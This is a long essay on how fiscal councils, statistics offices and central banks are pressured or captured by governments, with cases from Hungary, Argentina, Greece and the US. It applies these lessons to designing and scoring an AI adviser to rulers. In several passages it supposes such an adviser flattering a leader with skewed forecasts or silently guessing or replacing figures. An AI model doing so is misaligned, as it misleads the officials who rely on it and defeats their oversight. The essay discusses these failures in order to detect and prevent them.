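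The IMF's *Fiscal Council Dataset* lists 54 such bodies at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010.

### Three forecasters compared

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has worked for Congress since 1975. Britain set up its Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010 and moved official forecasting there from the Treasury. The Dutch CPB, founded in 1945, became a budget watchdog in 1986.

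| | CBO | OBR | CPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Leaders of Congress appoint for four years; either chamber can remove by resolution | Chancellor nominates for five years, renewable once; a House of Commons committee must approve and can veto a dismissal | The government appoints |
| Money | Yearly vote of Congress | Treasury | Economics ministry, to which the CPB belongs |
| Data | Legal right to request it from executive agencies | Legal right to government information | Ministries' own figures, from inside government |
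| Must anyone use the forecast? | No, though Congress usually does | The government adopts it or explains to Parliament why not | No, but cabinets customarily build the budget on it |

The CBO and the OBR are each most exposed to the politicians they work with most closely. A majority in either chamber of Congress can dismiss the CBO's director, though the president cannot. The chancellor chooses when to commission the OBR's forecasts but cannot dictate their contents.

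The CPB appears to have the weakest formal protections, yet Dutch parties ask it to assess their platforms before elections. A minister who distorted its figures would undermine assessments that his own party will want in the next campaign. That shared interest probably protects the CPB better than a dismissal clause would.

### Comply or explain

The British duty to adopt the forecast or give reasons is a form of "comply or explain". The European Commission recommended the same principle in 2012 for the bodies that monitor national budget rules.

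Suppose a council forecasts 1 percent growth and publishes the figure, with its data and methods, a month before the budget. If the finance minister builds his budget on 1 percent, he has nothing to explain. He may prefer 3 percent, because higher growth brings in more tax and makes a tax cut look affordable. The rule allows this, but he must tell parliament by a fixed date that he has departed from the forecast and why, for example because he expects his labour reform to bring more people into work. The council can answer him in public, and a year later everyone can see whose figure was closer to actual growth.

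Publishing the advice exposes any open departure from it, so p is close to 1 in the inequality V + pC ≥ G. Publication may also lower G, the leader's gain from tampering, because he can now disagree with the adviser without corrupting it. But G does not fall to zero, since a leader often wants the adviser's name on his figure. Parliament, voters and lenders impose the penalty C, and if none of them cares why the minister chose 3 percent, he can give any reason without penalty.

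### How far official forecasts drift

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compared budget forecasts with results in 33 countries, 26 of them European. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2 percent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead. They also overestimated growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons. Honest forecasters also make larger errors over longer horizons, but their errors roughly cancel out instead of producing a growing average overestimate.

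American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3 percent of GDP. That was roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits, so their governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. Overestimated growth explains much of the error. In Frankel's data, each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP, so a minister who forecast 3 percent growth instead of 1 would hide a deficit of about 1 percent of GDP.

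Countries that use the euro must keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and Frankel found their forecasts more biased than those of other countries, especially in booms. Leaders met the target by changing their forecasts. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's work, found that most countries that broke the limit still forecast, every year until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be under it.

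The same problem could arise if an AI adviser's estimates had legal force. If a law barred a leader from starting a war unless his adviser put the chance of success above 50 percent, he would have a strong reason to push the estimate over that threshold. Requiring him only to explain why he went against the estimate would give him less reason to influence it.

Frankel found no optimism in the budget forecasts that governments hoping to join the euro made in the five years before entry, though their growth forecasts were too high. He suggests that an optimistic budget forecast would have gained them nothing, because admission depended on the actual budget.

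### Outside panels, and whether councils help

Chile depends on copper exports, and its government must decide each year how much of its revenue will last. A rule introduced in 2000 lets the government exceed its deficit target only when output is below trend or copper is below its ten-year trend price. Two panels of outside experts make those judgements. The budget uses the panels' estimates, so the finance minister cannot substitute his own.

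Frankel credits the panels with removing the bias. Chile saved most of its copper revenue in the boom of 2003–08, and the president's approval ratings fell because she refused to spend it. When the recession came in 2009 she could spend freely, and within a year she and her finance minister were the most popular officials since the return of democracy. A leader can therefore benefit from honest figures, even if she loses popularity at first.

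The statistical evidence for Chile's panels is weaker than the story suggests. Chile's official one-year-ahead forecasts underestimated the budget balance by an average of 1.4 percent of GDP from 1977 to 2009, but the panels did not exist for most of those years. This pessimistic error was also larger than the average country's optimistic error over the same horizon. A forecaster who is blamed only for shortfalls has a reason to guess low, and a leader who relies on low guesses may turn down projects he could afford.

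Comparisons across IMF members associate well-designed councils with better forecasts and sounder budgets. The councils that do best are independent in their daily work, produce or assess forecasts, monitor budget rules and speak up in public. But Kopits points out that a government that already wants discipline is more likely both to set up a council and to forecast honestly, and that nobody can observe how the same government would have behaved without one. The IMF's dataset also records what the law provides but not whether governments respect it, a difference that mattered a great deal in Hungary.

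### How Hungary's council fell

Hungary's parliament created a Fiscal Council in November 2008, after years of deficits and creative accounting. Its three members had non-renewable nine-year terms, and parliament could remove them only for cause. Nobody who had been active in a political party in the previous four years could serve. The council had its own staff, and public bodies had to give it any data it needed, including confidential data, within two weeks. Parliament elected the members unanimously, although the main opposition party, Fidesz, had not supported the law.

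At first, Hungary's fiscal council could influence the government through publicity alone. When the Socialist government proposed to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies, the council protested and the government backed down. After Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010, it revived the proposal and passed it over the council's objections.

The protections then failed one after another:

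1. The new government avoided formal contact with the council, and nothing in the law obliged it to answer.
2. Fidesz filled the presidency and the audit office with loyal members of parliament. Both offices nominated council members, and the president could have sent a bill back to parliament.
3. The government withheld some of the information it owed the council.
4. In November the council criticised the 2011 budget, and a Fidesz member of parliament proposed cutting its funding to almost nothing. WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives the cut as 835 million forints to 10 million.
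5. Parliament abolished the staff, changed the membership and narrowed the council's task to a general opinion on the budget.

The nine-year terms went last, and nobody had to breach the rule on dismissal, because parliament simply rewrote the law that contained it.

Most of this is the account of Kopits, who lost his post and is hardly neutral about the government's motives. But a news report from the time, MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010), suggests that the criticism was fairly mild. It describes a complaint that the budget did not show how its figures followed from its assumptions, along with a projection that the deficit would still fall. Kopits adds that the council thought the government's medium-term projections were grossly optimistic about the effects of a flat income tax.

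The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch institutions published a letter of protest, and more than 700 academics and public figures signed a petition. The extra interest that investors demanded on Hungarian debt rose back to its level at the start of the year, though they were also reacting to new taxes and the takeover of private pension funds. None of this stopped the government, but in the same period it failed to oust the central bank governor because the European Central Bank objected that this would violate the Maastricht Treaty. Kopits thinks only similar European standards could have saved the council.

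### A veto without a staff

The rebuilt council consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the audit office, and a part-time, unpaid chair appointed by the president. Unlike under the old council, parliament could not pass a budget without its consent. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* quotes the European Union's criticism that this amounted to a veto over an elected legislature. For its three-year outlook, *A Költségvetési Tanács hároméves kitekintése 2025 decemberében* (2025), the Hungarian Fiscal Council still relied mainly on calculations by the audit office and the central bank.

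After Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election, his successor, Péter Magyar, said that the 2026 deficit had been heading above 8 percent of GDP, against official targets of 3.7 and later 5 percent, according to Mediafax's *Scandal în Ungaria pe deficitul bugetar*. Magyar benefits from a high figure because it excuses delays to his own promises, but a bank economist agreed that the 5 percent target had been unrealistic. If Magyar's figure is right, Hungary's fiscal council, which can block the budget, had consented to one with a deficit target more than four points of GDP too low, though later spending may account for part of the gap.

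In July 2026 the new majority abolished the veto. *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports a vote of 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session. *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz* (Racz, 2026) describes the amendment as a way to stop Orbán from undermining his successor through constitutional law. A veto gives a leader a reason to capture the body that holds it, and the captured body can still hold the veto after that leader has left office. Designers who want to give an AI adviser more than a right to publish should expect the same.

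### Pressure on the CBO and the OBR

The CBO estimated in June 2025 that President Trump's main tax and spending bill would add about $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. In January 2026 a Republican congressman introduced a resolution to remove the CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, and a separate bill proposed renaming the agency the "China Budget Office". The Lobby News' *Removing the Director of the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) lists no action on the resolution after its referral to committee. Washington Monthly (2025) reports that some Democratic Senate staff also pushed to fire Swagel in 2021, before his term expired, and had drafted a list of replacements.

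The CBO's best protection may be that each party expects to be in the minority again and will then want someone to estimate the cost of the other side's bills. But Congress votes on its funding every year, so a hostile majority could weaken the office by cutting its budget, without dismissing anyone. Swagel requested $76.3 million for 2027 in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*.

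Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the OBR days after it mistakenly released its November 2025 forecast before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had presented her budget. Tetlow, in *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*, called Hughes's relationship with Reeves "fractious" and warned her against choosing someone who seemed more compliant. Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. Angeloni, in *Ex-MPC member Jonathan Haskel approved as OBR chair*, reports that the Treasury Committee approved him in July 2026, citing his "professional independence". By then the post had been empty for more than seven months. The committee can reject a weak candidate, but it has no power to make a chancellor nominate a strong one quickly.

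### A published baseline for an AI adviser

A government could require its AI adviser to publish a fixed set of baseline forecasts on set dates, covering measures such as growth, tax receipts, hospital waiting times and the cost of large projects. The set dates would stop the leader from choosing a convenient time to release them. The custodians of the adviser's configuration would publish the model version and standing instructions with the forecasts. They would also decide in advance how many times to ask the model each question, and publish the average of the answers so that no aide could pick the one he liked.

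The leader could still depart from the baseline, but he would have to say so. His explanation would need its own figure, because an AI system can write a persuasive paragraph for any position in seconds. Readers could later check a statement such as "The adviser expects the rail line to cost 9 billion and we expect 6, because we assume that land will cost half as much", but they could not check "We take a more optimistic view". Over several years, they could count how often the leader departed from the baseline and in which direction, and see whose figures were closer to the outcome.

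The design is only as good as the statistics the adviser uses. It also has the old council's weakness, because a majority that dislikes the baseline can repeal the duty to publish it.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance that a project will finish on time. An adviser who says 20 percent can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If he says 60 percent to please the minister, he can expect 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.32. The honest forecast has the best expected score, so an adviser judged this way can expect a worse score if he flatters the minister.

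Flattery can still hide in the average score. If the adviser skews five forecasts out of a hundred by that much, its average worsens by only 0.008, which is too little to notice. A scorer should therefore look separately at the questions in which the leader has a stake and check the direction of the errors, as Frankel did. In the example, the adviser would give projects a 60 percent chance of finishing on time when only about 20 percent did, and the error would favor the leader every time.

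Frankel needed almost 400 observations from 33 countries for his one-year figures, because each government publishes few budgets. An AI adviser can make hundreds of forecasts a year, so a bias would show up sooner. But whoever chooses the questions could include too many easy ones, and a good record on hospital waiting times would not prove that the adviser is frank about a war.

### Advice that nobody can publish

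No government will publish its adviser's estimate that an invasion has a one in five chance of success, because the enemy and its own soldiers would read it. If the adviser published forecasts on everything except one border, the omission would also be informative.

Confidential inputs are less of a problem than confidential conclusions. Hungary's fiscal council received secret data under a duty of confidentiality and published its conclusions. In war the conclusion itself is secret, and a government could delay its release. In a small procedural example, the CBO answered a House subcommittee's questions in May 2025 and, at the committee's request, waited a year to publish its answers (CBO, 2026). War estimates might have to be withheld for ten or twenty years.

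A penalty that far away may not deter a ruler. In the earlier example, a false forecast of victory was worth 10 to him, he would lose 3 by giving up honest advice, and the penalty was 20. Suppose the file is certain to open, but he sees only a one in four chance that anyone will then be able and willing to punish him. His expected loss is 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than the 10 he gains, so he distorts the forecast. At even odds the loss would be 13, and he would not interfere. A prime minister who expects the opposition to win an election within five years might reckon on even odds, but a ruler who expects to die in office would expect a lower chance of punishment.

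Sealed forecasts could produce a result sooner. Before the leader decides, the adviser would deposit its estimate with someone outside the leader's office, under a seal that reveals any later change. After a year or two, a small group with security clearance would open the estimates, score them and publish only the score. Parliament might learn that forty secret forecasts were biased toward the outcomes the government wanted by 15 points on average, without learning what any of them was about.

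The scorers would still need outcomes, so they could not score a forecast of how an invasion would go if it never happened. They could score the smaller predictions behind that forecast, such as whether a neighbour will call up its reserves by June or whether an ally will close its airspace. Someone would have to ensure that the adviser filed these predictions before every decision, including those a leader would prefer to make without asking it.

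## Falsified national statistics and the data an adviser depends on

A government that cannot dismiss or reprogram an honest adviser may still be able to falsify the statistics that the adviser uses. Suppose a president asks an AI system whether workers are better off than they were a year ago. Wages have risen 22 percent, and the statistics office reports inflation of 10 percent. Real wages, meaning what wages will buy, therefore appear to have risen about 11 percent (1.22 / 1.10 ≈ 1.109). But prices have actually risen 25 percent, so real wages have fallen about 2 percent (1.22 / 1.25 = 0.976).

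If the official price index understates inflation, an AI adviser that relies on it can mislead the president even though the model has made no mistake, so neither inspecting its instructions nor consulting a clean copy would expose the error. The president may conclude that workers who strike over pay are agitators, and refuse a rise that would only have restored the purchasing power they had lost. The false index would also distort every other figure that economists adjust for inflation, such as growth and poverty.

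### How Argentina changed its price index

Argentina's inflation passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) reports that in January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and fired the people who computed and published the consumer price index. A timeline in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) shows that the government had earlier tried to find out which shops the institute sampled. Officials could then have pressed those shops to hold prices down, without tampering with the index itself.

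During 2007 official inflation stayed below 9.7 percent, while people surveyed expected it to reach 30 percent by the end of the year. To get a measure that the government could not influence, Cavallo wrote software that recorded the prices on a large supermarket's website every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He combined them using the official weights for each type of product. Over that period his index showed average annual inflation of 20.14 percent, against 8.38 percent in the equivalent official series.

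Because one supermarket's website may not represent a country, Cavallo used the same approach in four other Latican American countries, where his average inflation rates came close to the official ones. In Chile he found 3 percent and the government 3.19, and in Venezuela he found 27.43 and the government 29.38. In Argentina the gap between his figure and the official one remained when he switched to a smaller online shop with richer customers, when he counted only goods under price controls, and when he rebuilt the official basket of basic foods. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the price of the online basket jumped, but the official one barely moved.

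The official index rose and slowed at about the same times as the online one, and Cavallo could reproduce it closely by taking a third of the online inflation rate. He infers that officials probably altered the totals, which only a handful of people saw, and left alone the individual prices that many employees collected. If he is right, INDEC's files contained accurate prices, and an AI adviser with access to them could have calculated the true rate, which it could not have done from the published index alone. Custodians of an adviser should therefore ask for original records, though a government that alters totals has a strong reason to refuse.

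The false index lowered Argentina's official poverty rate to 9.9 percent in early 2011, compared with Cavallo's adjusted estimate of 25.9 percent. It also made the official statistics inconsistent with each other. Statisticians calculate economic growth by removing inflation with a separate measure, the GDP deflator, which had moved closely with consumer prices until 2006. After 2007 the official deflator rose much faster than the consumer index. Had it matched the index, reported growth would have exceeded 10 percent for several years, which nobody would have believed. A model could have spotted that discrepancy using official data alone.

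The government also raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with its own inflation figures. At least some of its decisions were apparently based on the real rate. Cavallo suspects that officials meant to hide what they thought was a temporary rise and then found it harder each year to admit the lie. Putkaradze's model of lying advisers is based on the same assumption.

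### Fines for economists, and a censure

The chance of discovery, p in the inequality V + pC ≥ G, was close to 1 within a year or so. Private economists tracked small baskets of goods, and provincial governments published higher inflation rates. The government said the economists' samples were too small, then punished the people who collected them. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters imposing large fines and threatening jail if they kept publishing. Cavallo reports that most complied. Seven provinces, which depended on federal tax money, announced that they would stop publishing too.

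Members of the International Monetary Fund must supply it with accurate data. In July 2011 the IMF (2011) welcomed Argentina's promise to work with its staff on better figures. In September 2012 the IMF (2012) regretted the lack of progress, and on 1 February 2013 it censured Argentina. Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reports that this was the Fund's first censure of a member and that it opened the way to Argentina losing its voting rights. President Cristina Fernández denied any wrongdoing, according to MercoPress' *IMF censures Argentina remedial measures expected by September* (2013).

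Argentina missed the September deadline. That December the IMF acknowledged that work on a new index was under way, and Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF* describes a new timetable running to February 2015. The Fund lifted the censure in November 2016, after voters had replaced the government and its successor had introduced a new index. This was almost ten years after the takeover of INDEC. The IMF's penalty, C, was real but slow, and the government evidently thought it could tolerate the censure.

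### A statistician prosecuted for a correction

The official who corrected Greece's false figures ended up in court. When the debt crisis began in late 2009, "Greek statistics" was already a byword for fraud, and the country's European creditors demanded accurate data. Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, became head of ELSTAT, a newly independent statistics agency, in August 2010. That November he sent revised deficits for 2006 to 2009 to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office.

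Greece's official deficit for 2009 was 15.6 percent of GDP. In Liberal.gr's *Γιατί η υπόθεση ΟΠΕΚΕΠΕ θυμίζει ΕΛΣΤΑΤ*, a lawyer who defended staff of ELSTAT, the Greek statistics agency, recalls that the main accuser claimed the real figure was 3.9 percent, among the lowest in Europe. Prosecutors charged Andreas Georgiou, ELSTAT's former president, with inflating the deficit. Judges cleared him three times, the last in 2019, according to Xafa (2025), *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*.

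Georgiou did worse on a charge of breach of duty, for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. A court acquitted him in 2016, but an appeal court convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. Yet the European code of practice gives the head of a statistics office "sole responsibility" for publishing its figures. He also lost cases for "simple slander". The American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021) explains that under Greek law a person can commit this offence by saying something true that damages another's reputation.

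The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial when it convicted him of breach of duty. In September 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that Greece's Supreme Court had annulled the conviction. Xafa, a former IMF board member who has long supported Georgiou, argues that both main parties gained from the idea that he had inflated the deficit, because it let them blame foreign lenders for austerity.

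Eurostat and the lenders accepted Georgiou's figures, and Greek governments used them. But any statistician who found an embarrassing error in those years could see that Georgiou had needed about fifteen years to clear his name, even though he was right and the law protected the head of the office on paper. An AI adviser depends on the people who have to decide whether to report such errors.

### A dismissal in Washington

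In August 2025 President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published a weak employment report. According to CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*, the report showed just over 70,000 new jobs in July and cut the earlier estimates for May and June by 258,000. Trump claimed without evidence that she had "faked" the numbers. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers answer its survey.

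The American figures do not appear to have been falsified as Argentina's were. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, finds no evidence of manipulation since McEntarfer's dismissal. The bureau has continued to report bad news, including months of job losses. Trump withdrew his first nominee, a critic of the bureau, after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's own staff. He told senators that he would be its only political appointee and that career staff would approve any change in methods. A few hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal.

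Its data have got worse in a less dramatic way. Mutikani reports that the bureau has cut the sample behind its consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes for lack of money. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 left the United States without an unemployment rate for October. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. None of this is falsification. But an AI adviser asked how unemployment changed that autumn has to guess the October rate, and a fluent system may do so without mentioning that the figure was never collected.

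### What night-time lights reveal

Places that grow richer generally become brighter at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images of night lights to estimate how far autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Because lights are a crude measure of output in any one country, he measured how much growth in reported GDP accompanies a given growth in lights, rather than converting brightness directly into income. He then tested whether that ratio, called an elasticity, depends on the type of regime.

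Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly GDP growth by roughly 35 percent, so that true growth of 4 percent is reported as 5.4 percent. The estimate comes from comparing reported GDP with night-time lights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical democracy reports 3 percent more GDP when its lights grow by 10 percent. A dictatorship with the same growth in lights would report about 4 percent more.

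Dictatorships might differ from democracies in other ways that affect lighting, such as how many people live in cities or have electricity. Martinez allows for many such differences and still finds the gap. The timing also points to manipulation. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. Poor street lighting would not explain the larger gap before elections, because it does not become more common then.

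His estimate is an average over many countries and years, so a ruler cannot use it to tell whether last year's growth figure for his own country is false. Not every statistic from an authoritarian government is too flattering. Venezuela's official inflation rate, for example, was slightly higher than the one Cavallo measured.

Officials below the ruler also have reasons to exaggerate. Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist, compared the growth that Chinese provinces reported with their electricity figures, which attract less attention. The two diverged more in years when a province changed its leaders, as one would expect if officials inflated their results to win promotion. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, seems to have known about the problem when he ran a province. A press article reposted on the blog Volewica (2023) describes a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007 in which he called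 GDP figures "for reference only" and said he looked at proxies such as electricity use.

An AI adviser could do what Li did, but the method works best while few people know about it. If a ruler began promoting governors whose provinces used more electricity, factories would soon be running machines just to use power.

### Distortion without an order

In all the cases so far, somebody decided to change a number or punish the person who published it. Frightened people can also distort a ruler's data without being told to. Suppose a village's harvest report passes through five offices on its way to the capital, and each office adds 3 percent because a poor result could end a career. A harvest of 100 tonnes is then reported to the capital as about 116 tonnes (100 × 1.03⁵). Each official has exaggerated only slightly, and an investigator who checked one office would find a discrepancy small enough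 to pass for a mistake.

Memories of past punishment can sustain falsification for a long time. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* reports that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. The next census-takers did not need to be told to report a larger population.

The abstract of political scientist Eddie Yang's "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, describes an experiment with AI and a dataset on Chinese censorship. The more censorship and repression there already was, the less accurately AI identified what to censor. As in Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, frightened people hide their complaints, which leaves few examples of dissent for a program to learn from. Accuracy fell further in crises,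 when people say what they had been hiding.

Although Yang tested censorship rather than advice to rulers, an adviser that estimates public opinion from the same posts would have the same trouble at the same moments. Collecting more posts would not easily fix this, because the people writing them are equally frightened. Automated censorship may leave the adviser even fewer posts to use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese platforms use AI to block sensitive posts before they spread, whereas censors used to delete them afterwards.

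*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Wallace, applies the argument to rulers themselves. In a democracy, people can contradict a bad system through open channels such as elections and a free press. An autocrat has fewer of these channels, and AI trained on data his own state has shaped may confirm what he already believes. He is then likely to act on that belief. If the system reports that a province is content, he may reward its governor, and governors elsewhere learn to send similar reports.

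Rulers know they have this problem. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) gives it as the reason authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read and set up petition systems. An adviser with access to such polls would be better informed than one with only newspapers, though people who fear the police may not trust pollsters enough to answer honestly.

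Data from freer countries are one partial remedy, since Yang found that they improve the censors' AI. By the same logic, a model trained on what exiles and foreigners write might contain more information about a country's discontent than its own ministries have. However, Yang and a co-author warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored text from authoritarian states can also shape AI built in democracies, so a foreign model may already reflect some of the official version.

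### Can a model work out the truth?

An adviser can sometimes check official statistics against data its government does not control. Cavallo needed only a website and the official weights to measure prices, and the government could not interfere with his software because it ran remotely. A country's imports also appear as exports in its trading partners' customs records, which its own officials do not write. An AI adviser could collect and compare hundreds of series like these every day, more than a small staff of economists could manage.

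Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that governments might report more honestly if outsiders routinely corrected their figures using satellite data. In the inequality, such corrections would lower G, the leader's gain from tampering, because anyone who had seen the corrected figure would no longer believe the false one.

Independent data are scarcest on the questions where rulers most need frank advice. Satellites can count tanks, but they cannot show whether the crews have trained or whether spare parts exist. Customs records do not show how many people would join a protest. On such questions, an AI adviser may have only reports from frightened officers and police. It can then do no more than say so, give a wide range, and perhaps add how inaccurate similar reports have been.

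A model that always treats official figures as unreliable would also give misleading advice. In August 2025 it might have taken the large revisions to American jobs figures as a sign of fraud and supported the accusation against McEntarfer. Honest revisions follow a published method and go in both directions over time, whereas falsified figures tend to err in the government's favour, a bias Frankel also found in budget forecasts. Given enough years of data, a model can check for that bias before treating a discrepancy as suspicious.

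### When two series conflict

In the wage example, the statistics office reports inflation of 10 percent, while shop prices suggest 25 percent. A cautious model might average the two and use 17.5 percent, which makes real wages rise by about 4 percent. Neither source supports that result, since real wages rose 11 percent by the official figure and fell 2 percent by shop prices.

A useful answer would give the president both results, explain that they disagree on whether workers are better or worse off, and identify which one the evidence favours and why. Here the model could point out that the shop-price method agrees with official figures in neighbouring countries, and that the government's own deflator has been rising faster than its consumer index. The model should not quietly replace the official number with its own, because the president could no longer trace where his figures came from,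 and whoever picked the replacement series would gain a good deal of influence over him.

The adviser's mandate could require it to include an independent series in its answer whenever that series would reverse a conclusion. An inspector could test compliance by giving the model pairs of conflicting figures and reading what it wrote. A leader who disliked the rule could leave it in place and remove the independent series from the adviser's data sources, so the record of configuration changes would also have to cover changes to those sources. In Argentina in 2011, a custodian who maintained such a series might have received the same letter the government sent to economists who published their own inflation estimates.

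## Legal independence and actual independence in autocracies

Greek law protected the head of the statistics office, but prosecutors still spent years pursuing the man who held the post. Political economists call legal protection de jure independence and protection in practice de facto independence. Their most thorough comparisons of the two cover central banks, including those in dictatorships, and are the best available evidence on whether an AI adviser's charter would restrain a ruler whom no court can overrule.

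### Reading statutes and reading behaviour

Indices such as Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti's measure legal independence by scoring the clauses of a statute. For example, *Panel dataset on de jure central bank independence in 21 OECD countries* gives a law 1 if it makes removing the governor impossible and 1/8 if it leaves removal to a single executive body. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, scored statutes this way for 192 countries from 1970 to 2023, and Romelli, in *Data on Central Bank Independence*, applied 42 criteria to the charters of 155 central banks, some going back to 1923.

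A total score can understate the importance of a single clause. The four provisions on the governor together make up only 20 percent of Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti's weighted index. If they count equally, a ruler who gives himself the power to dismiss the governor at will lowers the bank's score by at most 0.05 out of 1, even though every later decision may depend on his goodwill.

De facto independence is harder to measure. The simplest measure is how often governors leave early, but an obedient governor may stay for years. Binder (2024) instead read the regular country reports that two forecasting firms write for investors and recorded when politicians were pressing a central bank. Others look for concessions, where interest rates fall after a government demands lower ones. All these methods miss a private request that the governor obeys and never mentions.

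### Why dictators pass laws they could ignore

Autocracies give their central banks almost as much legal independence as democracies do. Bodea, Garriga and Higashijima (2017), in *Economic Institutions and Autocratic Breakdown*, counted 130 central bank reforms in autocracies between 1970 and 2010, and 102 of them increased legal independence. The average legal independence score was 0.45 in autocracies and 0.48 in democracies. Redwood (2022), in *Personalism and the politics of central bank independence under authoritarianism*, found a wider gap, 0.41 against 0.52. Both papers use the same legal index, so the difference probably comes from how they classify countries as autocracies or democracies.

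A dictator who can ignore a law may still make the central bank legally independent to impress outsiders. Foreign investors take legal independence as a sign of creditworthiness, and the IMF has made some of its loans conditional on central bank reform. Governments also copy their neighbours and trading partners. In Redwood's data, autocracies with more foreign investment had higher legal independence scores, as did those whose neighbours had independent central banks, but taking part in an IMF programme made no detectable difference.

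Bodea and colleagues add that a ruler can blame an independent central bank when things go wrong. In January 2017 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, removed the head of the central bank after unrest over new larger-denomination banknotes, which Maduro himself had ordered. A ruler who had advertised the independence of an AI adviser could likewise say after a lost war that he had followed the best forecast available.

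### When the law restrained spending

Bodea and colleagues argue that laws making central banks independent sometimes bind rulers who never meant them to. In a dominant-party regime, where a ruling party controls policy, leadership selection and the security apparatus, the ruler needs money for jobs, housing and other favours to party supporters. He would like to order the central bank to lend him more than the law allows, but other party leaders take part in decisions and can object, so the bank's refusal may stand. He then has less to hand out, his support weakens, and the regime is more likely to fall.

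They tested this on 94 autocracies from 1970 to 2012, recording whether each regime collapsed in each year. Collapse meant that power passed to a different kind of ruling group, and only about half the collapses led to democracy. For dominant-party regimes, the estimated risk of collapse in a given year was 0.4 percent where the bank's legal independence score was 0.1, and 6 percent where it was 0.8. If those risks stayed constant, the chance of collapse within ten years would be about 4 percent for the first regime and about 46 percent for the second.

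Bodea and colleagues' estimates imply that, as predicted, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.8 in dominant-party regimes lowers government spending by about 2.4 percent of GDP in the following year. They found no such effect in military regimes.

High legal independence for the central bank did not affect the risk of collapse in personalist, military or monarchical regimes. Bodea and colleagues suggest that the law had no force in personalist regimes, where nobody constrains the ruler. They accept that in the other two, a royal family or a junta might enforce a rule against its own leader. But monarchies and military regimes do not depend on buying the support of a mass party, so a strict central bank would be less dangerous to them. The lack of an effect on collapse is therefore weak evidence about whether a king obeys his own statutes.

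The causal claim is less secure than the large estimates make it seem, because a regime that is already failing may reform its central bank to reassure lenders. Bodea and colleagues respond that only four of the 130 reforms came in the year before a collapse, none of them in a dominant-party regime, and that the result holds when they use legal scores from several years earlier. They also estimated the effect using only the part of each country's score that its neighbours' laws could predict. That estimate is about twice as large but much less precise, and it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

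Bodea and colleagues' examples of dominant-party regimes with high legal independence include Senegal, Ivory Coast and Niger, which share one regional central bank. No president among them can rewrite its statute alone, so the restraint may have come from the other member states rather than from party colleagues. The main result held when Bodea and colleagues removed each country and each region in turn, so these three countries do not produce it by themselves.

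If the result is right, a law can bind a ruler where he shares power, but it may also contribute to the collapse of his regime. Bodea, Garriga and Higashijima (2020) warn in *Central Bank Independence and the Fate of Authoritarian Regimes* that promoting such reforms may have this unexpected political effect as well as the expected economic ones. Outsiders might welcome the collapse of a dictatorship, but a dictator who knew of this research would hesitate to grant legal independence to any other institution.

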